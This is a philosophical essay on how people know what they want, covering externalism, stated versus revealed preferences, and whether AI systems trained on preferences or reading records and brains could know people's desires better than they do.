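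To find a similar rule for desires, Byrne imagines that a companion asks where he would like to eat, at a distant sushi bar or at an Indian restaurant just over the road. He thinks about the food, the décor and the journey, not about his own mind. This suggests the rule that if doing something is the best option, you should believe that you want to do it. But he might want sushi too while thinking the Indian restaurant slightly better. Or the companion might be a bore who will refuse to publish his poetry unless they have dinner. Going would then be the best option, although he doesn't want to go. Byrne therefore replaces "best" with "desirable", in the sense of pleasant or delightful:

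If φing is a desirable option, believe that you want to φ.

Here φ stands for any action. The rule can lead to mistakes. For example, a man lying miserably on his sofa may know that a bike ride in the sunshine would be delightful and still not want to go. Byrne thinks such a man will usually avoid the mistake because he knows that he intends to stay on the sofa, even though there is nothing good about staying there, and this stops him from concluding that he wants to cycle. Otherwise the rule is reliable because people tend to want what they consider desirable. Since it works much less well for other people's desires, it would explain both privileged and peculiar access.

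This account would be circular if people had to know what they desired before they could tell what was desirable. Byrne replies that when he is deciding whether to join an argument in the department lounge, he wonders whether people will applaud his remarks or whether he will embarrass himself, not whether he wants to join in. Marcus, in *Knowing what you Want*, objects that the account still depends on facts about the person's own mind. When someone wants apple juice because it tastes good, what matters is that it tastes good *to them*. Byrne's partial answer is that tasting a dish seems to be a way of investigating the dish. Even rats, which presumably have little self-knowledge, can tell good tastes from bad ones.

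Philosophers tend to doubt that this kind of account can work for anything except belief and perhaps perception. Roche (2023) notes this doubt in *Introspection, transparency, and desire* and then defends a version for desire.

A slow switch does little harm to either Moran's method or Byrne's when the desire is new. Suppose Biff, after ten years in London, asks himself whether it would be nice to grow chicory and decides that it would. If his question was about the British leaf, so is his belief that he wants to grow it. If Moran is right, Biff formed the desire by deciding, so the desire is about that leaf too. Byrne's account does not guarantee this match, but people usually want what they judge to be desirable, and moving to London need not have changed that.

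Either method can fail when Biff uses it to report the plan he made in America. That plan may still be for the American leaf, whatever he now thinks about the British one. He may then have two desires and correctly report only the new one. Even without a switch, judging that something is desirable today is a poor way to find out what one has wanted for thirty years, but people can often check by remembering what they had in mind. Biff remembers having chicory in mind, but that doesn't tell him which leaf he wanted.

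### Katherine and the second child

Lawlor's example shows how someone might look for a desire she already has. Katherine is watching her young son sleep when she is startled to hear the words "Have another" in her head. She realises she has been thinking on and off about a second child, but she can't tell whether the words are an instruction, an answer or a question.

Katherine begins to notice her thoughts and feelings. Putting away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. When an acquaintance mentions her own pregnancy, Katherine feels something that could be envy. This might be enough for her to say "I want another child" and feel that the matter is settled. But she has felt wistful about her son growing up for months, so the new feelings may be weak evidence that she wants another child. She may try out the sentence and find that it seems wrong.

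If so, she starts to question herself more actively, replaying the scenes that keep coming back and asking why they do. She imagines a newborn's cries and getting up at night to feed it, enjoys dwelling on these scenes, and later recalls how she felt as she imagined them. She might also keep the old baby clothes for a while instead of giving them to charity, partly to see how it feels to act like someone who wants another child.

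A woman with one son may try to find out whether she wants another child by imagining having one. The belief that she does want another may make sense of everything she has imagined. She then begins to feel hope and excitement, and asks how she and her family might manage it instead of whether she wants it. But she may notice that the child she imagines is always just like her son, and wish she could keep him at this age forever. She then concludes that she wants to have her son all over again, not to have a second child.

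Lawlor argues that Katherine infers what causes her imaginings. This is the first option in Boghossian's trilemma, but his regress argument does not refute it, because Lawlor does not say that all self-knowledge is inferential. She accepts that people often seem to know immediately that they want something cool to drink. She claims that inference is an ordinary way of knowing less simple desires, including conscious ones. Sydney Shoemaker suggested that a rational person who wants something will say yes to the question "Shall I give you this?" and can know the desire that way. Lawlor replies that if somebody asked Katherine "Shall I give you another child?", she would still have to pay attention to what the question made her imagine and feel.

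Lawlor also thinks Moran confuses knowing what one wants with knowing what to want. Katherine can set aside whether a second child would be affordable or good for her son and still ask whether she wants one. She might find out that she does and decide against having one. This seems right, and it explains why good reasons for having a child may not settle whether she wants one.

The method gives her peculiar access, since nobody else can observe her imaginings, but only modest privileged access, because nothing guarantees that she has found the right cause. Lawlor notes that some people cling to their first answer because uncertainty makes them anxious, while others never trust any answer. Katherine also nearly mistakes the content of her longing. She is right that she longs for something, and she understands the words "another child", but they don't describe what she longs for. So people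 can be wrong about the content of their wants without misunderstanding a word or changing their surroundings.

After a slow switch, this method faces a problem that closer attention cannot solve. Katherine can tell the two possible desires apart because they lead her to imagine different things. When Oscar keeps picturing a village spring, he may work out that he misses the place and not just his childhood, but the spring would look the same whether he longed for water or twin water. He also has to describe what he wants using the concepts he has now. If he has lost the concept of water but his old longing has somehow kept its content, he will correctly trace what he imagines to that longing but describe it as a longing for twin water.

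### The pleasure one expects

Marcus objects that inference gives people the wrong kind of knowledge of their desires. He describes Issa, who is hungry but doesn't know what for. Her roommate Rudy tells her she wants ice cream, because she is always happy when she eats it and always sorry when she eats anything else. Issa believes him and goes to the freezer. She may know that she wants ice cream, but the thought of it does not tempt her, and she is acting on Rudy's advice. In a second version, she is listless and goes to get ice cream because it has helped before. In a third, she wakes up in the night craving a bowl of it and goes straight to the freezer. Marcus holds that the third case is the only one in which she knows her desire from the inside, as people do when they simply act on what they want.

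Marcus discusses desires that involve the prospect of pleasure, including desires about careers and places to live as well as food. He thinks that to have such a desire is to take pleasure in imagining its object. This pleasure is a "shadow" of the pleasure the person expects from the real thing. Someone enjoying ice cream does not have to infer what she is enjoying, and Issa likewise does not have to infer what she is craving. So he rejects both Byrne's and Lawlor's inferences as explanations of the normal case, though he accepts that Katherine's kind of reflection can lead people back to a desire they had lost touch with.

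But imagination can mislead people. Someone who has longed for an affair with a film star may have one and be miserable, even though the star behaves exactly as expected. Marcus thinks it is most accurate to say that this person only thought they wanted the affair. On his view, people know what they want only if the thing they pursue brings the pleasure they expected. He concludes that people have limited authority about their desires, because whether they are right depends on what happens, or would happen, when they get what they pursue. People can be wrong in this way without repression or self-deception. For example, someone better suited to poetry may pursue philosophy just because they have too little experience to imagine either life accurately.

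There is good reason to resist this description. Wittgenstein said in a lecture that what a person wishes now is not a matter of future experience, since the wish may never be fulfilled. Marcus can answer that it is enough if the thing *would* have pleased the person. But people also say that they wanted an affair and that it was a terrible mistake. Marcus recognises this way of talking but considers it secondary. It fits Baumann's distinction better, because the unhappy lover got exactly what they wanted and was wrong about how it would feel. Marcus's condition seems to be one for knowing what one will enjoy. People often mean this by knowing what they want, but it does not always settle what a person desires.

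Marcus's condition also makes Oscar's move to Twin Earth irrelevant. On Oscar's first morning there, a glass of XYZ gives him all the pleasure he expected from a glass of water. By this standard he knew what he wanted and got it, although an externalist would say that he has not had the water he wanted. Marcus restricts his account to desires for which the person's own enjoyment is the measure of success, and the externalist's verdict was least convincing for those desires. The account does not cover the desire of a bride who cares whether her ring is gold, and not only whether she enjoys wearing it.

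The ordinary mistakes are worse for the person, but easier to discover. If Katherine had a second child when she wanted her first one over again, she would probably notice that something was still missing. The unhappy lover discovers the mistake within weeks. But Oscar could drink XYZ for the rest of his life without being disappointed, so he would never discover his mistake by drinking it.

### Commitments and avowals

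Akeel Bilgrami and Victoria McGeer base a person's authority about what she wants on what she does after she says she wants it. Bilgrami distinguishes desires that are commitments from urges. If a woman sincerely says that she wants to learn Greek, she commits herself to trying, and if she then watches television every evening, she has reason to criticise herself. Her laziness does not show that she lacked the commitment, provided that she accepts the criticism and tries to do better. Bilgrami thinks that what a responsible person sincerely says about her commitments cannot be false, even when her urges conflict with them. This comes close to making her infallible, but only about her commitments, and only about whether she has the attitude rather than what its content is.

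McGeer puts more weight on living up to one's word. People who say what they want usually then make the statement true through their actions and by shaping their later thoughts and feelings. The woman has authority because only she can live up to her claim that she wants to learn Greek. If she regularly fails to, other people will reasonably stop relying on what she says. McGeer's view explains privileged access as something people have to maintain, and again it mainly concerns the attitude.

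Both views are plausible for desires that guide a person's plans, but less so for cravings, since nobody has to live up to a craving for ice cream. Both also have to account for Russell's jilted man, who says he wants to travel and lives up to his word by going round the world, but still wants revenge. The people Lawlor describes as clinging to their first answer may also try to live by it. By living up to what they said they wanted, people can come to want it without finding out what they wanted before.

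A slow switch makes it harder for people to keep their word, because keeping it over many years requires knowing what they said. Biff may sincerely try to keep his commitment to grow chicory and still grow the wrong plant. His sincerity guarantees that he is committed to something, but he can't learn from it which plant he committed to grow.

Dorit Bar-On, in *Speaking My Mind* (2004), holds that someone who sincerely says "I want some water" is expressing the desire itself, much as a child does by reaching for the glass, rather than reporting something she has found out about herself. That explains why it would be strange to ask her how she knows. According to Lawlor, this is a theory of why such statements have special authority, and it is compatible with many views about self-knowledge, including the view that no special knowledge lies behind them. It therefore best supports a person's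 right to have others take her word.

Avowals can still be wrong. Jim might sincerely say that he wants to be chief executive when he has no such desire. Moving to Twin Earth does not make such mistakes more likely. When Oscar's thirst prompts him to ask for water, his words normally match his desire, whichever liquid it is for. A waiter would have no business telling him that he doesn't want what he has just ordered, even though Oscar cannot learn from his avowal which liquid he wants. If he is describing an old longing, however, his present words may no longer match it.

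As Bernecker complained, Burge's account covers content but not attitude. Most of the accounts in the table cover attitude but not content, at least for twin contents. The table describes what each account implies if it is correct, not how well people's statements about their wants match their choices.

| Account | How people can go wrong without a switch | Whether a slow switch makes it worse | Authority it supports | Content or attitude |
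|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell: a desire is for whatever ends the restlessness | They have too little experience of what brings relief | No, because either liquid brings relief | Little; observers may know better | Content |
| Moran: people settle what they want by asking what is worth wanting | Their desires ignore their verdict | Only for desires formed before the move | Peculiar access, through making up one's mind | Attitude |
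| Webber: desires show in how things strike a person | Tiredness or inattention misleads them | It adds a difference that does not show | Peculiar access | Both, except for twin contents |
| Byrne: people infer their desires from what is desirable | They do not want what they find desirable | Mainly for desires formed before the move | Privileged and peculiar access | Mainly attitude |
| Lawlor: people infer their desires from what they imagine and feel | They pick the wrong cause or settle too soon | Yes, because the imaginings fit either liquid | Peculiar access and modest privileged access | Both, except for twin contents |
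| Marcus: people know a desire when its object brings the expected pleasure | They misjudge what they will enjoy | No, because either liquid brings the pleasure | Peculiar access, subject to later experience | Content, as far as it affects enjoyment |
| Bilgrami: a sincere word expresses a commitment | They mistake an urge for a commitment | Yes, over which thing they are committed to | Near-infallibility about commitments | Attitude |
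| McGeer: people make their word true by living up to it | They fail to, or they create a new desire and miss the old one | Yes, if they no longer know what they meant | Privileged access that they have to maintain | Mainly attitude |
| Bar-On: an avowal expresses the desire itself | They have no such desire to express | Only when they describe old desires | The right to have others take one's word | Mainly attitude |

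## What a stated preference is evidence of

When Oscar asks a waiter for water, the waiter can judge what Oscar wants only from what Oscar says and whatever else he knows about him. He can't use any of the methods by which Oscar might have found out that he wants water. Economists call what people say they want a stated preference, and what their choices suggest they want a revealed preference. A stated preference can be evidence of several things, and it may be good evidence of one but useless as evidence of another.

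### Five things a listener might learn

Suppose Nora, an American who has lived in London for some years, tells her neighbour Tom, who is going to the market, "I want endive." Like Biff, she has never noticed that Britons and Americans use the word for different plants, and she can't tell the plants apart. Tom knows about the difference in usage.

Her remark is evidence that she wants something, though she may be naming something only because Tom offered to shop for her. It is also some evidence of the content of her want, meaning which of the two plants she wants. Tom might try to learn from it what would satisfy her, how strongly she wants it, and whether endive would be good for her.

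Someone could believe Millie when she says she wants milk and still not know what would satisfy her, since she doesn't want spoiled milk. Grant and Phillips-Brown, who give this example, compare her with two people at a party who both say they live in Paris. Brigitte lives just outside the city limits, so if someone presses her, she has to take the statement back. Yannick lives in the Marais, which is in Paris, so he has nothing to take back. Like Millie, he has only left something out. *Underspecifying Desires* (2023) likewise argues that the words after "wants" may state a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for satisfying the desire.

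Grant and Phillips-Brown work out the rest of what people want from what they are disposed to do, since people are generally disposed to satisfy their desires. If Tom had watched Nora shop, he would have seen her put back the wilted heads and known not to bring her one. But he would not have learned which plant she wants, because she would pick up either if the label said "endive".

The bare words "I want endive" also reveal little about the strength of her want. Researchers often estimate strength from choices instead. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the model that is most common in machine learning, known as Boltzmann rationality. In this model the probability that a person makes a choice *c* depends on its expected utility, E[*U*(*c*)], which stands for how much the person values what they expect from it:

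P(*c*) ∝ exp(β E[*U*(*c*)])

β measures how consistently a person chooses what they value most. If β is zero, they choose at random, and as it grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. Suppose Nora buys endive rather than lettuce on nine shopping trips out of ten. In the model, β multiplied by the difference in utility is then about 2.2, the natural logarithm of nine. We can't tell from this alone whether she much prefers endive and shops carelessly, or slightly prefers it and shops with care. If she tells Tom that she doesn't much mind which he brings, that may be evidence that her preference is slight.

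Whether endive would be good for her is a further question. Darwall (2006) points out in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* that what people want, even rationally, can diverge from what benefits them. For example, many environmentalists work hard for results that may come only after they are dead. Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson accept that welfare is not the same as getting what one prefers, but defend the use of preferences in welfare economics as good but fallible evidence of welfare. Sarch (2015) replies that economists still have to show that people's self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence, or at least the best available.

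How reliable stated preferences are depends on the circumstances. Scanlon, in *The Significance of Choice*, observes that his choice from a menu usually predicts what he will enjoy, but less well if he is drunk, doesn't know the cuisine, or is trying to impress his companions with his French. It also matters who else could choose. In an exotic restaurant, he might get a meal more to his taste if a knowledgeable friend ordered for him.

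| What "I want endive" may be evidence of | How it could mislead Tom | Whether externalism adds a doubt |
|---|---|---|
| That Nora has the attitude | She is only being polite | Hardly |
| Which content her want has | The word has two uses, and she may have either | Yes |
| What would satisfy her | She does not mention that it must be fresh | Yes, because the content limits what can satisfy her |
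| How strong the want is | She asks for everything in the same tone | No |
| What would be good for her | She misjudges how it will agree with her | No, though the two plants might affect her differently |

### The traveller on the wrong train

When people say what they want, they often leave out why, and the reason can matter more to a listener than any detail of the thing itself. On the philosophy podcast Elucidations, Agnes Callard described a man who is desperate to get to New York. He pushes through a crowd and jumps onto a departing train, then hears an announcement that it is going to Chicago. A moment earlier he could have sincerely said, "I want to catch this train," and although he caught it, it is hard to say whether he got what he wanted.

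Suppose a man who wants to get to New York says he wants to catch a particular train. He catches it, but it doesn't take him there. One could say that he got what he said he wanted, because his desire to catch the train was satisfied, while a separate desire to get to New York was not. His one statement would then stand for several desires, since he wants to reach New York to see a doctor, and to see the doctor to be cured. Alternatively, one could say that he never really wanted to catch this train and wanted only to get to New York.

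Callard rejects both answers and holds that the traveler has a single desire with two sides. Its object is the particular thing he pursues, catching this train, and its aim is what makes that object attractive, getting to New York. If he did not really want to catch the train, on the grounds that it was only a means, then he did not really want New York or the doctor either, and in the end he wanted nothing in particular, only whatever is good. But if the desires are separate, it is odd that his desire to catch the train would have vanished at once if he had learned where it was going.

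The objection to separate desires is the weaker of the two, because one desire can depend on another without being part of it. Bert, for example, stopped wanting arthritis treatment when the doctor corrected him, but he still wanted relief. Callard concedes that neither objection is a refutation.

When a man shouts that he wants to catch this train, his words are excellent evidence of the object of his desire, but no evidence of its aim, such as getting to New York. A porter who knows the man is going to New York should tell him that this is the Chicago train, not hold the door for him. The porter doesn't need to settle how many desires the man has to do this.

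Externalism plays no part in this mistake, because the man can point to the train he wants and is wrong only about where it goes. Still, knowing someone's aim can make an externalist difficulty harmless. If Nora only wants something bitter to go with a rich supper, either plant will do, so Tom need not work out which one her word applies to. He would need to work that out if she wanted to make a salad she used to have in Ohio.

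### How much the same words can add

Suppose Tom does try to work it out. The following figures are invented. He knows only that Nora is American and has lived in London for some years, and on that basis he gives a probability of 20% to her word "endive" having its British content, and 80% to its having its American content. The odds on the British reading are therefore 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. When he learns something new, he should multiply these odds by a likelihood ratio:

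likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the British reading is right) / P(evidence if the American reading is right)

Nora now says again, "I want endive." She would say the same words on either reading, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 0.25 and the probability at 20%. Tom would have no more reason than before to choose one plant over the other, even if she repeated the sentence a hundred times or swore to it.

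Then he learns that she only started cooking after she moved to London. Suppose this is true of 60% of the expatriates whose word has the British content, but only 10% of those whose word has the American content. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the odds rise to 1.5, a probability of 60%. Counting people gives the same result. Of a hundred expatriates like Nora, twenty use the word with its British content, and twelve of those started cooking in London. Eight of the other eighty did too. So of the twenty who started cooking in London, twelve use the word with its British content.

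Nora can give Tom evidence that she wants endive by repeating her request. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that she wants it and that she was just being polite, and that someone who wants it is four times as likely to phone and remind him as someone who was being polite. If she phones, the probability that she wants it rises from 50% to 80%. Her insistence is good evidence that she wants what she calls "endive", but it isn't evidence about which plant that is.

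For an externalist, Nora's history is evidence of which plant she wants and also helps determine which one it is. The calculation simplifies by treating her history only as evidence. Tom's 60% reflects how little he knows about the rest of her history and how little anyone knows about how much exposure it takes to change what a word applies to. If there is sometimes no fact about which plant a person wants, he should also assign some probability to that possibility.

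Nora can give better evidence by describing what she wants, as Biff could by asking for the salad he had on Tuesday. A description helps only if it fits one reading better than the other. "That bitter leaf" fits both plants, and Oscar's "the clear stuff in the taps" fits whichever liquid is in the taps. Most useful descriptions mention a particular place, occasion or sample. But thinking about a particular salad may lead Nora to want the leaf that was in it, when she had wanted something less definite or something else.

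She is probably also Tom's source for when she learned to cook. She knows who taught her, which shops she has used and what her friends call things, and nobody else was present for all of it. So even if she cannot tell by reflection which plant she wants, she may be the best witness to the facts that would let her or anyone else work it out. Like Biff's knowledge, hers is not armchair knowledge, and somebody who had followed her for years could have it too. She may also not realise which facts matter until Tom asks. Oscar would be a poor witness even if asked, because he knows nothing about the move.

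### What people said they valued in AI answers

Researchers who compare what people say they want with what they choose often find a gap, but the gap usually has nothing to do with twin contents. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 people from PRISM, a public dataset that other researchers had collected from online workers in late 2023. Participants first rated from 0 to 100 how important it was that an AI system's answers be factual, safe, creative, helpful and so on, and then rated actual answers. Chen and colleagues analysed seven of these attributes.

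The participants then held about six conversations each. At the start of each, up to four models replied to the same message, and the participant scored every reply from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 replies from 21 models. Chen and colleagues compared replies to the same message from the same person, so a generous rater or an easy question could not distort the comparison.

To test whether people rewarded what they had said they valued, Chen and colleagues needed to measure how factual, safe or creative each reply was. They first used features of the text. They counted numbers and capitalised words to measure factual content, counted cautious phrases to measure safety, and used the variety of the vocabulary to measure creativity. People's stated priorities hardly matched their ratings on these measures. When people had rated an attribute as more important, the extra weight they gave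 to the corresponding feature averaged 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Chen and colleagues got a different result when they measured a reply by how *other* participants had perceived the model that wrote it. People who cared relatively more about creativity, for example, gave relatively higher scores to models that others found creative, and the average over the seven attributes was 0.93. The average fell to −0.06 when the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong attribute, so the match was not just due to everyone liking the better models.

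Participants also rewarded features that the survey never mentioned. Length had the strongest association with the ratings. A reply one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.56 points higher, other things equal. A person's relative priorities among the seven attributes did not predict how much weight they gave to length. But people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave it less weight, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. People seem to have described their own taste fairly accurately when they spoke about something as concrete as length.

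A model that ignored personal differences correctly predicted which of two replies a given person would score higher for 65.8% of pairs. Adding people's stated priorities did not detectably improve its accuracy, and the most useful personal information improved it by only 0.13 percentage points.

The contrast between the two measures has more than one possible explanation. The counts were crude, since a reply can be full of names and dates and still be false. Other participants' perceptions were averaged over many people, which makes them steadier than any count. Models that did well on one attribute also tended to do well on all of them. Chen and colleagues accept that averaging may account for part of the difference. The models are also three years old, and a participant who finds every current model factual might reward other things.

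Externalism does not explain the gap between the participants' stated preferences and their ratings. They filled in the survey and rated the replies in the same surroundings, so we have no reason to think that the content of "factual" changed for them in between. They could also see how long each reply was, whereas Oscar cannot tell water from XYZ. If they were ignorant of anything, it was how much length affected their scores, and internalists should expect that kind of ignorance as much as externalists should. The participants lived in 35 countries, and some may have used a word like "safe" differently from others, but that would not mean that any of them failed to know what they wanted. The survey also asked how much each attribute mattered, so it bears on the strength of people's preferences more than on their content.

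### Saying so as a decision, and as consent

So far Tom has treated Nora's words as evidence of what she wants. But people often say "I want this one" in order to choose it. If Nora tells a waiter, "I want the endive," she has ordered it, even if she would rather have soup.

Ruth Chang, a philosopher of law at Oxford, thinks that for some choices, people have no earlier preference for their words to report. *Human in the Loop!* calls these hard choices. One option is better in some ways and the other in different ways, as with living in the country or the city, but neither is better overall, and they are not equally good. Chang says such options are "on a par" and that it would be wrong to choose between them by flipping a coin. According to an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), a person who could be either a commercial lawyer or a philosopher can drift into one of the careers, or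 she can commit to philosophy, which gives her a reason to be a philosopher that she did not have before.

On this view, a friend who correctly predicted someone's choice would still not have made it for them. Cheng (2025), in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, reports that Chang applies this to machines, which might predict how someone would commit but cannot commit for them. This would hold even for a perfect digital twin, a computer model of a particular person.

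It is unclear whether people can create reasons simply by committing themselves. Someone who decides to become a philosopher may just feel more strongly than she did last week. But one can accept a weaker claim, close to McGeer's view that people make what they say true by living up to it. When she announces that she is going to be a philosopher, she is telling her friends what she has decided, so it would miss the point to reply that she prefers law, judging by everything she said last year.

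Scanlon explains why people may want to make a choice themselves even when somebody else would choose better. Although his wife would be more likely to get an anniversary present she liked if she picked it herself, he wants to pick it because his choice shows what he feels and remembers about her. He calls this the demonstrative value of choice. Choice can also have symbolic value. He might prefer to order his own dinner, and get a worse one, rather than admit in public how little he knows about food.

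A person can also consent to something while giving little evidence that he wants it. Scanlon, in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, describes someone with a deadline who clicks "Agree" on terms and conditions without reading them. The click is almost no evidence that he wants what the terms provide, yet the company will treat him as having agreed to them. Conversely, if Tom came across Nora's diary and read that she would love someone to repaint her kitchen, he would have excellent evidence of what she wants but would not have her permission to start painting.

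What a person has agreed to may also differ from what she wants. If Nora orders endive in a London restaurant, the waiter may reasonably take the word as Londoners use it, and if he brings that plant, she has to pay for it. She has ordered what Londoners call endive, although what she wanted may depend on her own history. Externalism therefore threatens everyday orders less than it threatens self-knowledge. More serious kinds of consent are different, because a surgeon who knew that a patient understood the name of an operation differently could hardly rely on its usual meaning.

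### Whether to take people at their word

The distinction between evidence and decision matters for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act reliably by people's values. Developers often ask people which of two replies they prefer, then train a model to produce more replies like the preferred one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this wrongly treats preferences as basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. In their view, people judge the options by concepts such as beauty, honesty or health, weigh these judgements against one another as far as they can, and then decide.

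A bare preference leaves all of this out, so it is a poor guide to what the person would want when the options change. For example, someone who knew only that Callard's traveller preferred catching this train to missing it would help him onto the wrong train, the one to Chicago. People may also be unable to finish weighing their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person might have no preference between these without being indifferent.

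Preferences also change, sometimes because people have adapted to addictive or oppressive surroundings. A system that serves only their present preferences may help keep them in those surroundings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow the norms of a good assistant rather than just try to satisfy its user's preferences. The people the assistant affects would have to negotiate and agree on those norms.

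This is a good argument against treating a recorded preference as conclusive evidence of what someone values, but it doesn't justify overruling that person. If Nora's preferences come from her own reasons, she should be the one to revise them, and her stated reasons deserve as much attention as her stated preferences.

Darwall gives the best case for deferring to what people say, because his argument does not require them to be good judges of their own welfare. Parents may reasonably make a small child eat her broccoli over her protests, but not when she visits them in middle age. Darwall holds that pressing her then would be disrespectful even if eating it would make her better off, after allowing for how much she values making her own decisions. His reason is that an adult has the authority to demand that others let her make such choices. Mill's argument that people are the best judges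 of what will please them also supports deference, but experiments showing that people judge badly could undermine his argument and not Darwall's.

This authority has limits. Scanlon thinks a law that restricts people's choices for their own good is likely to seem justified when they stand to lose a great deal, their choices would do little to protect them in the circumstances, choosing for themselves expresses little that they care about, and the tendency to choose badly is so common that the law does not mark anyone as inferior. He thinks seat belt rules burden people very little, though he knows others disagree.

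Tom has no such reason to overrule Nora about a salad, and he means to bring her what she asked for. But to do so, he has to decide which of the two plants her word applies to. The respectful thing to do is to ring her from the market and ask where she last had it. If she doesn't answer, he can buy what the stallholder calls endive, which is at least the plant she has been buying under that name since she moved to London.

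## Whether an AI could know what a person wants better than the person does

Tom has to ring Nora because he knows so little about her history. An AI assistant that had kept her receipts, messages and travel records for years might not need to. Whether it would then know what she wants better than she does depends on what we count as knowing what she wants. It might know which of the two plants she wants, or what would satisfy her, or it might only predict what she will say or choose. An assistant could predict perfectly that Nora will ask for "endive" without knowing which plant she wants. It could also know that nothing on the stall would satisfy her, because everything there has wilted, without having foreseen that she would go shopping.

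### A brain scan without the surroundings

An AI that could read a person's brain completely might still be unable to tell what the person wants. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis asked how to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means, given all the facts about him as a physical system. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) takes up the same problem for AI systems, whose workings researchers can inspect far more fully than a brain's. He wants researchers to build a "thought log", a running record of a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes, and he lists externalism among the difficulties. If what a system represents depends partly on its environment, researchers cannot work out what it represents from its internal states alone.

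People present the same difficulty. On the day before the move, Oscar and his duplicate have matching brains but want different liquids. Let B be the state of a man's brain and W the content of his want:

B(Oscar) = B(duplicate), but W(Oscar) ≠ W(duplicate)

So no rule that takes only the brain state as input can give the right content for both men. A scanner using such a rule would be wrong about at least one of them, however fine its resolution.

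One method Chalmers reviews is probing, in which researchers train a classifier to tell from a network's internal activity whether, for example, a certain square on a game board holds a black tile. To train it, they have to know in each case whether the square holds one. Suppose a company trained a similar classifier on the brains of thirsty people on Earth, with the label "wants water". It would give the same label to Oscar's duplicate, and it would still give that label to Oscar after years on Twin Earth. Chalmers adds that probing does not obviously extend from beliefs to goals, because researchers would need independent information about the goals. With people, the obvious source is what they say they want, so the classifier might reproduce their mistakes too.

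A brain scan could still be good evidence about the attitude. It might show that Jim merely enjoys imagining himself as chief executive, or that Katherine's longing comes from memories of her son. Brain reading would then mainly threaten people's authority over whether they want something and why, an authority that externalism does not threaten.

Chalmers suggests several ways to log thoughts even if externalism is true. Interpreters could add facts about the surroundings to their input, though it is not obvious in advance which facts they need, and some may be unknown. They could settle for narrow content, which Oscar and his duplicate share. Or they could use the facts they have and, where facts are missing, replace a word like "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here". Such a description would be good enough for serving Oscar a drink, but not for choosing Biff's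 seeds.

June Ku's proposal for specifying human values to an AI also relies on something like narrow content. Ku would specify values by intensions, which are rules that assign a referent to each possible world, rather than by the referents. An assistant with the instruction "bring Oscar H2O" would serve him badly if he had always wanted XYZ. If it had the rule instead, it would bring whichever liquid his want picks out in the world that turns out to be actual. Someone could have written the rule in 1750, when nobody could have written the instruction in terms of H2O.

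The assistant would still have to find out which world it was in, but ordinary investigation would be enough for that. Getting the rule right is harder. Bert defers to other people about what "arthritis" means, so an assistant that applied his rule for the word to his will would spend the money on joints, as his executor did. Using intensions therefore prevents mistakes that come from ignorance of the surroundings, but not mistakes that come from a word that fails to express what the person values.

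### What the records could show

An assistant that knew Biff's surroundings could work out from his receipts and travel records, without scanning his brain, that the chicory he planned to grow as a young man in America and the chicory he ordered in London last night are different plants. Biff cannot tell this by reflection, so the assistant would have the comparative knowledge he lacks.

The assistant's advantage has limits. It relies on what Biff says or does to know that he wants chicory at all. It may also have to ask whether he is thinking of the old plan or of last night's salad. And if there is no fact about which leaf Biff now wants, more records will not help.

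On this point the assistant would be better informed than Biff, as a good biographer can know better than her subject what year he first went abroad. Once the assistant had explained about the two plants, Biff could read the records himself and know as much as it did.

### Whether its words are about water

To know that Oscar wants water, an assistant must be able to think about water, or at least refer to it. Many people doubt that a language model can, because it learns only from strings of symbols. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen replied in 2024 that people wrote those strings, and that those people's use of "water" has a history that goes back to H2O. In one of their examples, Luke has heard of the mathematician Peano only from an article consisting of a single false sentence, that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about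 Peano, so he refers to Peano despite knowing nothing about him. If Luke can do this by picking up the name from a community, a language model may be able to refer to water in the same way.

In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag replied that a word's history does not settle what it refers to. The history may explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to XYZ, which plays no part in it. But it does not explain why the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen, because wherever there was H2O there was also oxygen. Chemists' usage does not settle the reference either, because a chemist who asks for more warm water for a bath means something less exact by "water" than one running an isotope-sensitive experiment. Ostertag also cites Saul Kripke's condition that someone who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Whether language models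 can have such intentions is an open question. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) likewise argues that intentions are still needed if externalism is true, since a speaker can intend to refer to a thing while knowing nothing about its nature.

The point about oxygen seems less damaging than the point about intentions. It concerns how the community's word came to refer to H2O, which would be a problem even if there were no machines. However the word got its reference, Luke can borrow that reference. The important question for a language model is whether borrowing a word requires an intention to use it as other speakers do.

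If knowing what someone wants requires having intentions, and language models have none, it would be wrong to say that the assistant knows what Biff wants. But Biff could still learn what he wants from its output, much as people learn the temperature from a thermometer. Anyone else who read the output could then rival his authority about what he wants.

A language model also has Biff's problem, because it learned the word "chicory" from writers in both countries. When it prints "Biff wants chicory", its use of the word derives from both countries' usage. But it is better placed than Biff, because some of the texts it learned from explain the difference and it can use botanical names, which are the same in both countries.

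In *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021), a bank's system gives a mortgage applicant a credit score of 550, and she wonders what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank can tell her that the system was trained to match the scores human assessors gave in millions of old cases. But Cappelen and Dever warn in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) that an AI could use human words to express contents of its own. They imagine a system that searches medical, weather and traffic records for the cause of falling lifespans in a community and identifies a factor that no expression in our language describes.

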